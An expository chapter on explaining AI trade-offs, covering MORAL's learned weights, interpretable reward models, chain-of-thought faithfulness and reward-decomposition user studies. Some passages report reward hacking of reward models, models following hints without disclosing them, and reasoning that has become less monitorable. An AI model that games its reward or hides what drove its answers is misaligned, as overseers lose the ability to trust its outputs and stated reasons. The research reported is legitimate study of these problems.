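MORAL rescales each learned component f with the formula

rescaled f = f / |J|

where J is the average return, measured in f, of the policy that learned to imitate the expert. Suppose this policy helps six people in a run and earns 5 raw points for each, so that J is 30. After rescaling, each person is worth 1/6 of a point. One full point corresponds to as much helping as the imitating policy achieves in a whole run.

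This unit depends on the expert's ability. If the expert and the imitating policy help only three people, J is 15 and each person is worth 1/3 of a point. The robot would then value each person twice as much under the same printed weights, because it learned from a less capable expert.

The unit also depends on the reward function's zero point. In Delivery, every run has 50 steps, so adding 0.6 to each step's reward raises every return by the same amount, about 30, and leaves the best behaviour unchanged. But it doubles J from 30 to about 60, so each person is worth only 1/12 of a point.

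A hand-written task reward has no imitating policy, so there is no return to use as J. Suppose the designer leaves the task reward at one point per package, while each person helped is worth 1/6 of a point. At equal weights, helping a person then counts only a sixth as much as delivering a package, and the robot prefers A to B whenever the delivery weight is above 0.18.

This doesn't necessarily harm the robot's behaviour, because MORAL learns the weights from people's choices and can adjust them to the components' units. The risk is that users will see two weights of 0.5 and conclude that the robot gives packages and people equal priority.

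### What the average weight hides

MORAL trains the policy on the average weights, which is reasonable because a policy's score at those weights equals its average score over all plausible weights. But someone who knows only the average cannot tell how certain the choice is.

For simplicity, we assume that the weights add up to 1 and that every delivery weight between 0 and 1 is equally probable at first. Policy A is better if the delivery weight is above 4/7, which has a probability of 43 per cent. If the user then chooses A over B once, the Bradley-Terry model raises this probability to 78 per cent and the average delivery weight from 0.5 to 0.72. The average is now well above the threshold, but there is still a 22 per cent chance that B suits the user better.

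MORAL's weights do not need to add up to 1. Delivery and helping weights of 0.6 and 0.3 imply the same exchange rate as weights of 0.3 and 0.15, but the larger pair predicts more consistent answers. In a choice between A and B, the larger pair gives A a 65 per cent probability of being chosen, compared with 57 per cent for the smaller pair. Users should therefore compare the ratios of the weights, since their absolute size also reflects how consistently someone answered.

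In tests with two learned components, Peschl found that the average weights usually settled after about 30 answers, and that small differences between averages could lead to substantially different policies. With very few answers, the average can move away from the true weights, because answers that have ruled out weights on only some sides shift it towards those that remain. Peschl suggests this is one reason MORAL's selected questions did worse than random ones when very few questions were asked.

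The distribution can also be too narrow. The Bradley-Terry formula gives it a single peak, even if the answers come from two people with opposite priorities. The peak then lies somewhere between their priorities, and more answers make it sharper. As with the user who prefers C, a narrow distribution does not prove that the weights describe anyone's preferences.

### Noisy answers

The scale of the rewards determines how much a single answer changes MORAL's estimates. If every reward in the example is ten times as large, one choice of A over B raises the probability that A is the better policy from 43 to 98 per cent. It would then be almost impossible to tell a careless answer from a firm preference. Peschl and colleagues rescale the components partly to prevent this. In an earlier test without rescaling, Peschl multiplied the hand-written reward by ten. MORAL still did better with its selected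 questions than with random ones, but the results varied much more between training runs.

Peschl also tested random answers in the burning room, using 25 questions. Even when the simulated user had a 30 per cent chance of answering at random, the average result of three training runs did not differ significantly from the result without noise. However, the individual runs differed more as the noise increased, which matters to someone whose only robot depends on a single run. Peschl warns that in the worst case a developer would have to learn the weights again.

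Noise had a clearer effect in Delivery. Peschl suspects that contradictory answers can make the distribution settle on the wrong weights, because each answer narrows it. Even so, with 50 questions, the questions MORAL selected gave slightly better results with 30 per cent noise than random questions did with none.

One remedy is to multiply all the rewards by a small constant so that each answer has less influence, but the user then has to answer more questions. In these experiments the errors were independent of the runs shown, whereas a real person might consistently overlook broken vases. More answers from that person would not correct the mistake.

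### What to report with the weights

For the robot in the example, a useful report after the single choice of A over B could contain the following:

| Item | Delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Units | 1 point per package and 1 point per person helped |
| Ranges | 3 to 6 packages and 2 to 6 people helped, depending on the policy |
| Average weights | 0.72 for deliveries and 0.28 for helping, so one person is worth 0.39 of a delivery |
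| Uncertainty | 90 per cent probability that the delivery weight is between 0.33 and 0.98 |
| Switching point | below a delivery weight of 0.57, the robot changes from A to B, making 3 fewer deliveries and helping 4 more people |

With a learned component, the developer has to measure the unit, for example by comparing runs that differ only in whether the robot helps one more person. If the difference varies widely between situations, the component has no single unit, and the developer should report the range of values.

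The ranges show how much influence a weight can have. A large weight on vases doesn't affect the choice of policy if all the available policies break equally few. At a delivery weight of 0.6, the difference of three packages between A and B contributes 1.8 points in favour of A, and the difference of four people contributes 1.6 in favour of B, so the decision is much closer than weights of 0.6 and 0.4 suggest.

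The switching point takes the most work to find, because the developer has to know what the robot would do with other weights. With MORAL, this means training more policies on the same components with slightly different weights. The developer should measure everything these policies do, including behaviour that has no weight of its own, such as breaking vases in Delivery.

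## Weights and stated reasons in language models

Chatbots also make trade-offs, for example between answering fully and avoiding harm, and many get them from training with a learned reward function. A chatbot runs on a *language model*, a neural network that produces text one word or part of a word at a time. The language model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next word or part of a word is the action. Unlike the delivery robot, a language model can also write reasons for its choices. Users therefore have two possible sources of explanation: the reward function used in training and the reasons the model writes.

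### How a reward model scores an answer

The reward function for a language model is usually another language model with a different final stage, known as a *reward model*. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, describe the standard design. The network reads a prompt and an answer, turns them into a long list of numbers h, and combines these into one score:

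r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

This resembles MORAL's weighted sum, but the list has thousands of unnamed entries. Developers use the Bradley-Terry model to fit the network to people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. They then train the language model to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Suppose someone asks whether they can take two different painkillers on the same day. Answer A gives a detailed dosing schedule. Answer B is short and tells them to ask a pharmacist first, because some combinations are dangerous. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 1.6, training will favour B. But a developer can't tell from the scores whether B scored higher because it was more cautious, despite being less helpful, or because it was shorter.

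Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *VRM* that people first consider what matters for the prompt, such as safety for a dangerous request, and then judge how well the answer does on it. A network that scores answers directly, without that first step, may pick up accidental patterns, which a language model can exploit by repeating key phrases or adding irrelevant detail.

### Named attributes

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses in two separate steps. It first predicts ratings for 19 attributes, including helpfulness, honesty, safety and verbosity, then weights them according to the prompt.

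The ratings come from eight datasets with different scales, so the researchers converted all the ratings to a range from 0 to 1. They kept similar attributes separate when the raters followed different instructions. ArmoRM therefore has two attributes for helpfulness, one based on ratings by about 200 people in the United States and the other on ratings by the language model GPT-4.

A small *gating network* reads the prompt, but not the answer, and produces one weight for each attribute. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The researchers trained this network on ordinary choices between answers, while the part that predicts the ratings stayed fixed.

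Most of the attributes rose with the length of the answer, so any mixture of them would have rewarded long answers. To prevent this, ArmoRM corrects each rating before weighing it:

corrected rating = rating − λ × verbosity

The researchers chose a separate λ for each attribute so that, across a reference dataset, the corrected rating no longer correlates with verbosity.

The next table gives a worked example of the painkiller question with two attributes. All the numbers are invented, and, for simplicity, the safety rating needs no correction.

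| | Answer A: dosing schedule | Answer B: ask a pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Helpfulness after correction, with λ = 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Safety | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Score with weights of 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety | 0.52 | 0.74 |

B now wins, and a developer can state why. Helpfulness contributes 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06 points in favour of A, and safety contributes 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.28 points in favour of B. If the gating network had given helpfulness a weight above 0.67, A would have won.

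The length correction affects this trade-off, but a user who saw only the weights would miss it. With the uncorrected ratings, A would win at any helpfulness weight above 0.5, so at a weight of 0.6 the correction alone determines which answer scores higher.

The relative weights ArmoRM gives helpfulness and safety also change with each prompt, so a developer cannot describe its trade-offs with a single list of weights. They could report the average weights for a type of prompt, such as medical questions, and how much the weights vary within that type.

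ArmoRM performed well for its size. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, it scored 89.0. A conventional reward model built on the same base model scored 83.6, and one with about forty times as many parameters scored 89.3. But Wang and colleagues did not test whether the attributes or weights help anyone understand a score. The attribute names are better founded than MORAL's "help" label, because raters scored each attribute directly, but they still need an audit.

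Liu and colleagues also learn weights that depend on the prompt, and represent them by a probability distribution, which could show how uncertain the weights are. Their training treats the ratings of the preferred answer as evidence of what people cared about. If people prefer a recipe because it sounds tasty, and it also has an unusually high honesty rating, the model would learn that honesty mattered for that prompt. Developers should check such weights before presenting them as people's actual priorities.

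### Experts without names

Rating thousands of answers on each attribute is expensive, but a *mixture-of-experts* reward model can learn from ordinary choices between answers instead. It has several scoring units, called experts, and a *router* that weighs them according to the prompt, much like ArmoRM's gating network. Nobody assigns the experts roles, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one does.

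Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, collected the prompts for which the router gave each expert the most weight and had a language model summarise them. One summary reads "requests assistance with illegal, harmful, or sexually explicit activities". A user can learn from it which expert is active for such requests, but not whether that expert scores refusals higher or lower than answers that comply.

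In a later paper, *Beyond Routing Weights*, the same team (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) criticises this approach because routing weights show which prompts an expert receives but not how it scores the answers. The router takes only the prompt as input, so its weights are identical for both answers and cannot by themselves explain why one scores higher.

The paper proposes *contribution contrast*, which combines the routing weight with the difference between the expert's two scores:

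contribution contrast = routing weight × |score of answer A − score of answer B|

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the router gives expert 1 a weight of 0.9 for the painkiller question and expert 2 a weight of 0.1. Expert 1 scores A at 0.51 and B at 0.50, while expert 2 scores A at 0.20 and B at 0.90. Expert 1 then contributes 0.009 points in favour of A and expert 2 contributes 0.07 in favour of B, so B wins because of the expert with the smaller weight. Anyone who explained the result by the routing weights would wrongly attribute it to expert 1.

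To describe an expert, the researchers take the ten pairs of answers with the largest contribution contrast and have a language model summarise how the favoured answers differ from the others. They also change the training so that only a few experts contribute much to each decision, all experts get used, and different experts contribute in different cases.

They tested the method with 20 experts on a general collection of preferences and on preferences from Reddit. The table compares the method with the earlier model, whose descriptions come from routing weights.

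| Measure | General: routing | General: contrast | Reddit: routing | Reddit: contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the description and the expert's activity on new examples | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Expert prefers the same answer as the full model | 88% | 97% | 62% | 93% |
| Removing the expert changes the full model's choice | 0.6% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| Full model's accuracy in predicting preferences | 84.4% | 83.6% | 70.4% | 68.6% |

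The second and third rows cover the examples that rank highest for each expert. Agreement with the full model is a lenient test, because an expert with a large contribution pulls the total towards its preference. Agreement can also be high when the experts are useless as explanations. Without the changes to training, agreement reached 99.8 per cent on Reddit because all the experts had learned nearly the same thing.

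Removing an expert is a stricter test, and the effects were small. Even on Reddit, removal changed about one choice in 14. Contribution contrast also had no advantage over routing when both were tested on the same model, with removal changing 7.9 per cent of choices for contrast and 8.3 per cent for routing. Naming an expert therefore identifies a large contributor, but removing that expert usually leaves the model's choice unchanged.

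Five people also rated the examples and descriptions of five experts per method, and gave contribution contrast the highest ratings for both. Some descriptions directly concern helpfulness and caution, such as "Detailed, structured explanations rather than refusals or deflections". None of the 20 descriptions from the general collection mentions a preference for refusing dangerous requests. A developer could not conclude from this that the model lacks such a preference, because each description is based on only ten pairs. Wang and colleagues warn that their measures cannot show that a description is complete.

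### The price of readable experts

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* challenges the idea that making a reward model more readable only makes it worse. It keeps the architecture and data the same but trains the router to rely on few experts for each prompt and the experts to differ from one another. In a test with four known subject areas, 85 per cent of the prompts that ranked highest for an expert belonged to its main area, compared with 61 per cent after conventional training.

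This reduced accuracy. The readable model predicted 70.2 per cent of preferences in this test, compared with 72.9 per cent for the conventional mixture. On the general collection, the figures were 83.8 and 84.8 per cent. The loss in the first test came mainly from academic and professional questions, two broad areas where the router often failed to give the best expert the most weight.

The readable model did slightly worse than the conventional mixture on general preferences, but much better when adapted to preferences it had not encountered in training. The researchers kept the experts fixed and adjusted the router with 50 examples of a preference such as humour or scientific rigour. The readable model's average accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1 per cent, while the conventional mixture's rose by 9.6 points to 53.5 per cent.

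In another experiment, the researchers increased the weight of the expert most closely associated with an attribute. Giving that expert full weight corrected more than 60 per cent of the choices that the model had got wrong without it. A developer who adapts the router can therefore show which experts gained weight and test what the change does.

Hong and colleagues adapt a reward model without changing its weights by putting a few example choices in its input. The model infers from these examples which outputs to score higher. On one benchmark, more examples raised accuracy from 60.5 to 70.8. A developer could show the examples to users, who may find them easier to understand than weights, but the examples do not show what the model inferred from them.

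### Features inside the network

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small additional network used to find readable parts within a network. It translates the internal numbers into a much longer list of *features*, almost all of which are zero for any given text, and learns to reconstruct the original numbers from the few active features. Researchers then name a feature based on the texts that activate it.

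*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* is an early application of sparse autoencoders to a 7-billion-parameter reward model. It looks for the features that move the score up or down and uses them to write, by hand, an answer that exploits the reward model. *SAFER* (2025) looks for features related to safety and uses them to corrupt or clean the preference data.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, cut the network off halfway and insert the autoencoder there. The score is the sum of the active features, each multiplied by a learned weight, so a developer can list exactly how much each feature contributed. Their larger model has about 65,000 possible features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer.

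The names of the features are less certain. GPT-4o, another language model, gave the name "Ethical considerations" to a feature with a positive weight. The feature responds to advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also to "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A developer who relied on the name might report that the model rewards ethical behaviour, although part of the reward is for a polite closing phrase.

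Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could adjust a preference. They multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe answers by a constant. Scores rose for good answers to safety questions and hardly changed elsewhere. This is stronger evidence of the feature's link to safety than its name is, but it does not show how a language model trained on the new scores would behave.

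They report no loss of accuracy from using features. Their best model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model and 66.5 for ArmoRM. The same design did worse in the 2026 work on experts, where it was trained on the general collection. It was 75.7 per cent accurate, compared with 83.5 for a conventional reward model, and the descriptions had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the features' activity on new examples. The second comparison used a smaller base model and different data, so it does not refute the first, but developers should not assume that readable features will preserve accuracy.

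*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses features to study what preference data reward. It finds that a small number of readable features account for most of the preference signal in seven datasets. It also distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those people express in it. For example, if no pair contrasts a cautious answer with a direct one, the dataset cannot show how people trade caution against directness.

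Knowing exactly how much each part of a reward model adds to its score does not establish which parts cause the score. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) calculated the contribution of each of 64 parts of the network in ArmoRM and in Skywork, a conventional reward model. He then replaced each part's activity on one answer with its activity on the other and measured how the score changed. In one Skywork example, the last layers contributed the most, but replacing them had almost no effect, while replacing the first layers had a large effect. Across three examples, the correlation between ranking the parts by contribution and ranking them by the effect of replacement averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

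Nadaf explains that other parts of the network can compensate for a missing late layer, but everything after the early layers depends on them. Disturbing the early layers also disrupts how the model reads the text, so the preference may not arise there. The exact correlations mean little with only three pairs of answers per model, but the examples show why a developer should intervene on a part of the network before calling it the cause of a score.

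### Reasons in the model's own words

A user can also ask the language model why it recommended a pharmacist. It might reply that some painkillers are dangerous together and that it prioritized safety. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. These explanations are easy to understand and, unlike the reward model's weights, refer to the decision at hand. They are faithful only if the stated considerations produced the answer.

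Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question, for example that an expert thinks the answer is C. If the model then switches to C, the hint influenced its answer, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Published tests, including work from 2025, found that models often follow such hints without mentioning them. A convincing argument for C can therefore leave out the reason the model chose it.

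Another test changes the written reasoning. If researchers insert an error or cut the text short and the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on that part of the reasoning. Neither test guarantees that a model's stated reasons are reliable in general, because a model may disclose a crude hint and still omit a subtler influence, such as the user's tone.

Training can make explanations more persuasive without making them more faithful. One of the attributes ArmoRM scores is how well a response explains computer code. Raters can judge whether an explanation is clear and correct, but not whether it describes what happened inside the model. If they prefer a tidy explanation to an accurate one that admits the model guessed, the language model learns to write tidy explanations even for its guesses.

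Newer models are not necessarily easier to check. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model's reasoning is less monitorable, meaning less useful for detecting what the model is doing. A stated reason may still be true, but this finding weakens the case for accepting it without other evidence.

### What a user could be told

Suppose a developer trained a chatbot with ArmoRM, and the chatbot refers a user to a pharmacist. The developer can be nearly certain how much weight the reward model gave to safety for this prompt, because the gating network calculates it. They can be less sure what "safety" means, because the safety score predicts a yes-or-no label from a single dataset. A useful explanation would describe that label and how often the model predicts it correctly.

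The developer has much weaker grounds for saying that this weight caused the recommendation. The chatbot is a separate network, which may have learned to mention pharmacists whenever a medicine appears. Its statement that it put safety first is a hypothesis, which the developer could test by asking many versions of the question, some about harmless combinations and some about dangerous ones. If the chatbot answers directly about the harmless combinations and recommends a pharmacist for the dangerous ones, the developer can tell users that its caution depends on the danger, and report how often this held.

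Outsiders usually have to rely on such tests. Nadaf notes that nobody can apply his tools to the reward models that leading companies keep private, because the tools need access to the network's parameters. Without that access, a user can learn how the chatbot balances helpfulness and caution in the situations tested, but not which weights or features in training produced that balance.

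## Explaining a single decision

A developer with access to an agent's training can use *reward decomposition* to explain a decision, as well as testing the agent's behaviour from outside. Suppose the delivery robot leaves its route to help someone, and its owner asks why it didn't drive on. An agent trained by Q-learning picks the action with the highest Q-value. If "turn to help" has a Q-value of 3.4 and "drive on" has one of 2.8, the difference of 0.6 could come from helping the person or from sparing vases on the old route. Reward decomposition splits each Q-value by reward component, so the owner can see what the robot stood to gain and lose.

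### One bar per component

The *decomposed Q-value* of an action is the part of its Q-value that comes from one component:

Qᵢ(s, a) = wᵢ × expected discounted total of Rᵢ

The total covers everything that happens if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its combined policy from then on. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the parts add up to the ordinary Q-value. The next table shows this for the robot, with invented weights and amounts.

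| Component | Weight | Expected amount: turn | Expected amount: drive on | Bar: turn | Bar: drive on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| People helped | 0.25 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 | +1.1 |
| Vases broken, counted negatively | 0.25 | −0.4 | −2.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 | +0.5 |
| Total | | | | 3.4 | 2.8 | +0.6 |

The owner sees one bar per component for each action. The last column is a contrastive explanation of the choice, which *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) calls a *reward difference explanation*.

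The bars have to include the weights. Without them, the decision looks easy, because the robot helps 4.4 more people and makes only 2 fewer deliveries. After weighting, the gain and the loss almost cancel out. The unweighted amounts are still worth showing next to the bars, since an owner can picture two deliveries more easily than one point.

### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

Three bars are easy to compare, but some agents need many more. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention the video game Dota 2, where one agent's reward is the sum of more than ten quantities. They therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which has a positive and a negative part.

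The positive part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. To find it, one adds up the disadvantages and then collects advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds that total. Turning to help has one disadvantage, a loss of 1.0 on deliveries. The largest advantage, a gain of 1.1 on helping, is enough to outweigh it, so the positive part is "people helped".

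The negative part shows why every reason in the positive part is necessary. It is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds the sum of the positive part without its smallest reason. Here the positive part has only one reason, so the sum without it is 0, and the loss on deliveries exceeds that. The complete explanation is that the robot turned because the gain in helping outweighed the loss in deliveries. It includes the outweighed reason, as Knoks and Slavkovik would require.

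It also leaves out the vases, which contribute 0.5 of the robot's total lead of 0.6. An owner who sees only 1.1 against 1.0 will therefore think the decision was closer than it was.

A different weighting can make the vases matter to the decision again. With a weight of 0.6 on deliveries and 0.2 on each of the others, the robot loses 1.2 on deliveries and gains 0.88 on helping. Only with the gain of 0.4 on vases does the total gain exceed the loss, and the robot turns by a margin of just 0.08. This calculation keeps the expected amounts fixed. A robot retrained with the new weights might follow a different policy, and the developer would have to compute all the bars again.

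### Values for the policy the agent follows

The expected amounts must come from the combined policy. It may seem natural to train each component's Q-values separately, and one method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA) of 2017, does this to speed up learning. After each step, HRA moves the value for component i towards

rᵢ + γ × highest Qᵢ(s′, a′)

where rᵢ is the weighted reward just received, s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available there. Each component's value then assumes that the agent will do whatever is best for that component alone. The delivery value assumes that the robot will go on delivering, while the helping value assumes that it will go on helping, but it has time for only one of these. The sum of the values is generally too high.

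Juozapaitis and colleagues show the consequences in Cliffworld, a small grid with pieces of gold worth 10 points each and a treasure that is worth 15 and ends the run. The HRA agent reached the cell directly below the treasure, then pushed against the wall to its right until time ran out. The bar for treasure was about as high for going right as for going up, because the agent could still go up for the treasure afterwards. Going right also had a bar for gold, because it left time to fetch some. The comparison came out the same way at each step, so the agent never collected either.

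Their own method, drQ, first finds the action a⁺ with the highest total over all components in the next state. It then moves every component's value towards

rᵢ + γ × Qᵢ(s′, a⁺)

Each component's values are now calculated for the same future behaviour, that of the combined policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the values converge to the correct ones when a table stores them and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, but a version that used them came very close to the true values in Cliffworld.

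A third method, a decomposed form of the algorithm SARSA, also uses one policy for all components. But it evaluates the policy that the agent follows during training, which includes random actions for exploration, so the bars include the effects of mistakes that the finished agent no longer makes.

In Q-learning, the bars add up to the numbers the agent uses to choose its action. But MORAL's policy is a separate network, so its bars would have to come from predictors trained alongside it. These could misrepresent what drives the policy, as the critic did in CoinRun.

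There would also be no bar for vases, because MORAL has no vase component. If a "help" component also penalises broken vases, the last two components in the table merge. The bars for "help" then become 1.4 and −0.2, and almost a third of the 1.6 gain comes from the vase penalty.

### What developers can find in the bars

Juozapaitis and colleagues designed the method for developers first, and tried it on Lunar Lander, a simulation of a spacecraft landing on a pad. The reward includes penalties for crashing and using fuel, a bonus for landing safely, and several shaping terms that guide the craft towards a gentle landing. Close to the ground, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted of the shaping terms for speed and distance to the pad, although one would expect the risk of a crash to dominate there. The researchers saw the same pattern at most other decisions.

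Pure potential shaping adds the same amount to every action's expected return, so it could not have produced this result if the learned values were accurate. The shaping terms in Lunar Lander therefore either changed which behaviour was best or had inaccurate value estimates. Neither possibility would have been apparent from the total Q-values alone.

The bars also exposed a technical error. Some components can only subtract points, so their values should never be positive, but the HRA agent had huge positive values for the speed penalty. The researchers traced these to small early errors that the training algorithm amplified. A developer can check any penalty for positive values in the same way, including one for broken vases.

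If a reward function is written as code, a language model can split it into components. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads the code, identifies its meaningful parts and rewrites it to return a separate reward for each. The system then divides Q-values by component and by when the rewards are expected to arrive. This would work for MORAL's hand-written task reward, but a learned norm reward has no code that separates the part about helping from the part about vases.

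### What users learned from the bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people without training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decisions. They first predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did. Along with the agent's choice, one group saw six reward bars for each action, one saw saliency maps, one saw both and one saw neither. At the end, the participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

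The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither. In the pooled groups, people who had seen bars also scored significantly higher than people who had not, while the effect of the maps was only marginally significant. Of the 46 participants who mentioned that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen bars.

Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent seemed afraid of harming its allies. The bars showed large expected losses from damage to friendly forts, even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent apparently never attacked a friend when it had another option. Anderson and colleagues attributed these expected losses to SARSA, because the agent had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. The participants had read the bars correctly, but the bars reflected the agent's behavior during training, which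 was more careless than the behavior they were watching.

The explanations helped much less with predictions. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over time. At one decision, everyone who had seen only bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these participants needed the maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered, because a bar shows an expected reward but not the features of the situation that led to it. At three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some participants complained that they had too much information to combine.

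In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked about trade-offs more directly. Participants had to say which of two reward components an agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent between them. After screening, 127 people judged agents that drove on a motorway and 159 judged agents that played Pac-Man. Half the conditions included reward bars. The researchers also varied whether participants saw randomly sampled scenes or those where, according to the Q-values, the choice of action mattered most.

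Bars improved the answers significantly in both settings. Choosing important scenes helped only in Pac-Man, and only when there were no bars. Combining the two did not beat bars alone overall, though it may have helped when the agent's priorities were close. For a driver that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, 55 per cent of answers were right with bars and important scenes, and 44 per cent with bars and random scenes. Without bars, 26 per cent were right with important scenes and 18 per cent with random ones. The groups were small, so the difference between 55 and 44 could easily be due to chance.

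The Pac-Man result is less convincing than it looks. The agent that preferred normal pills earned 1 point for each, compared with 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost, but it concentrated on normal pills because the maze is full of them. The researchers therefore could not use the reward settings to determine the right answers, so they watched the agents play and looked at their Q-values. Participants with bars saw those same Q-values, which made the task easier for them. They also saw bars only for the chosen action, so they could not compare it with what the agent expected from the alternatives.

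A bar chart can show that an agent expects more reward from changing lanes, but not where the car would end up. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) proposes COViz, a video that compares the outcomes of two actions. From the same state, one car takes the agent's chosen action and another, marked in red, takes the action the agent ranked second. Both then follow the agent's usual policy for a few steps, so the viewer can see how their paths differ.

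Amitai and colleagues ran two studies using the motorway environment, and again asked participants which component mattered more. In the first, each participant saw one kind of explanation, and in the second, each saw all three.

| Share of correct answers | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary video without an explanation of the choice | 31% | – |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
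| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies, and the difference between COViz and bars was not significant. In the second study, participants always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but the first study did not have this problem. Amitai and colleagues also describe the bars as showing the chosen action when they appeared alone, and both actions when they accompanied the video. If so, some of the gain may come from being able to compare bars. Although the combination produced better results, more than half the participants in the second study ranked it last, and one called it too confusing.

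Both groups of researchers computed their bars with HRA, whose values may not match the agent's policy. Septon and colleagues checked that their motorway agent earned about as much reward as an undivided one, but this doesn't show whether the individual bars are accurate. Participants could also have succeeded with inaccurate bars, because a component with a large reward tends to have a large bar even if the forecast is wrong. The studies are therefore good evidence that bars show an agent's general priorities, but weaker evidence that they explain a particular decision.

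More recent work suggests that the labels on the bars matter a great deal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) had 100 people guess which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent had trained on. One explanation gave the expected reward for each of the next 40 steps but did not say what the rewards were for. Participants who saw it chose correctly in 34.9 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Most of the advantage came from an agent that lost points for staying alive, which they could recognise by its negative rewards. For the other three goals, they did little better than chance. When participants saw a video of the agent in a similar situation from its training, they chose correctly in 53.0 per cent of cases. If people depend on labels this heavily, a "help" bar that also contains vases will probably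 mislead them.

### Answers in terms of norms

A person asked about a choice would more often name a rule they would otherwise have broken than list expected scores. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that answers this way. In its example, a robot shops for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch but has given it enough money for only one. The robot has two rules, written in a temporal logic. It must never leave the shop with something it has not bought, and it must leave with as many things as possible.

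The robot measures how badly it breaks a rule by counting the objects for which it breaks it, so stealing two things is twice as bad as stealing one. Each rule has a weight and a priority. Among rules of equal priority, the robot minimises the weighted sum of these counts, much as MORAL would. When priorities differ, the higher-priority rule always takes precedence, so no number of extra purchases can justify a theft. The rule against stealing has the higher priority here, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

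When the user asks why something happened, the system works through several possibilities:

1. If it did not happen, the robot corrects the question.
2. If nothing else was possible, the robot says so.
3. Otherwise, the system constructs a run in which it does not happen and compares the rules broken in the two runs.

When the user asks why it did not leave with everything, the robot replies that it could have done so, "but that would have broken more important rules". The user can then ask how it would have done this, which rules it would have broken and why that would have been worse. The robot answers the last question by saying that leaving with glasses it has not paid for is worse than leaving without the watch. If the user asks why it bought the glasses, the robot says that buying the watch would have been just as good.

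In a companion paper, *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019), the same team lets users add a norm, remove one, or ask what the robot would do without it. A new norm automatically takes priority over older ones, so a "more important" rule may just be the most recent instruction. An honest explanation would mention this.

Kasenberg and colleagues showed dialogues to 89 people. Some read the full answers, others read answers without details of the alternative, and others read answers with the rules in a barely translated logical form. Participants rated the full answers highest for being understandable and for showing how the robot decides. Trust was significantly higher with the full answers than with the logical form, but not significantly higher than with the answers that lacked details. Kasenberg and colleagues did not ask participants to predict the robot's behaviour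 or identify its priorities. The ratings do not establish that participants understood the robot, because in the experiment by Towers and colleagues, people's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their accuracy.

The approach also works with norms that trade off against each other. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) explains the decisions of a program that schedules nurses. Breaking a rule adds penalty points, and the explanation for an assignment names the rule that the program would otherwise have broken. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3 points, while understaffing a shift adds 5 plus the number of missing nurses. If the penalties are summed, ignoring three preferences adds 9 points, more than the 6 for leaving a shift one nurse short. Calling adequate staffing "more important" would be wrong in that case,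 although a single staffing violation adds more points than a single ignored preference.

### What the two kinds of answer assume

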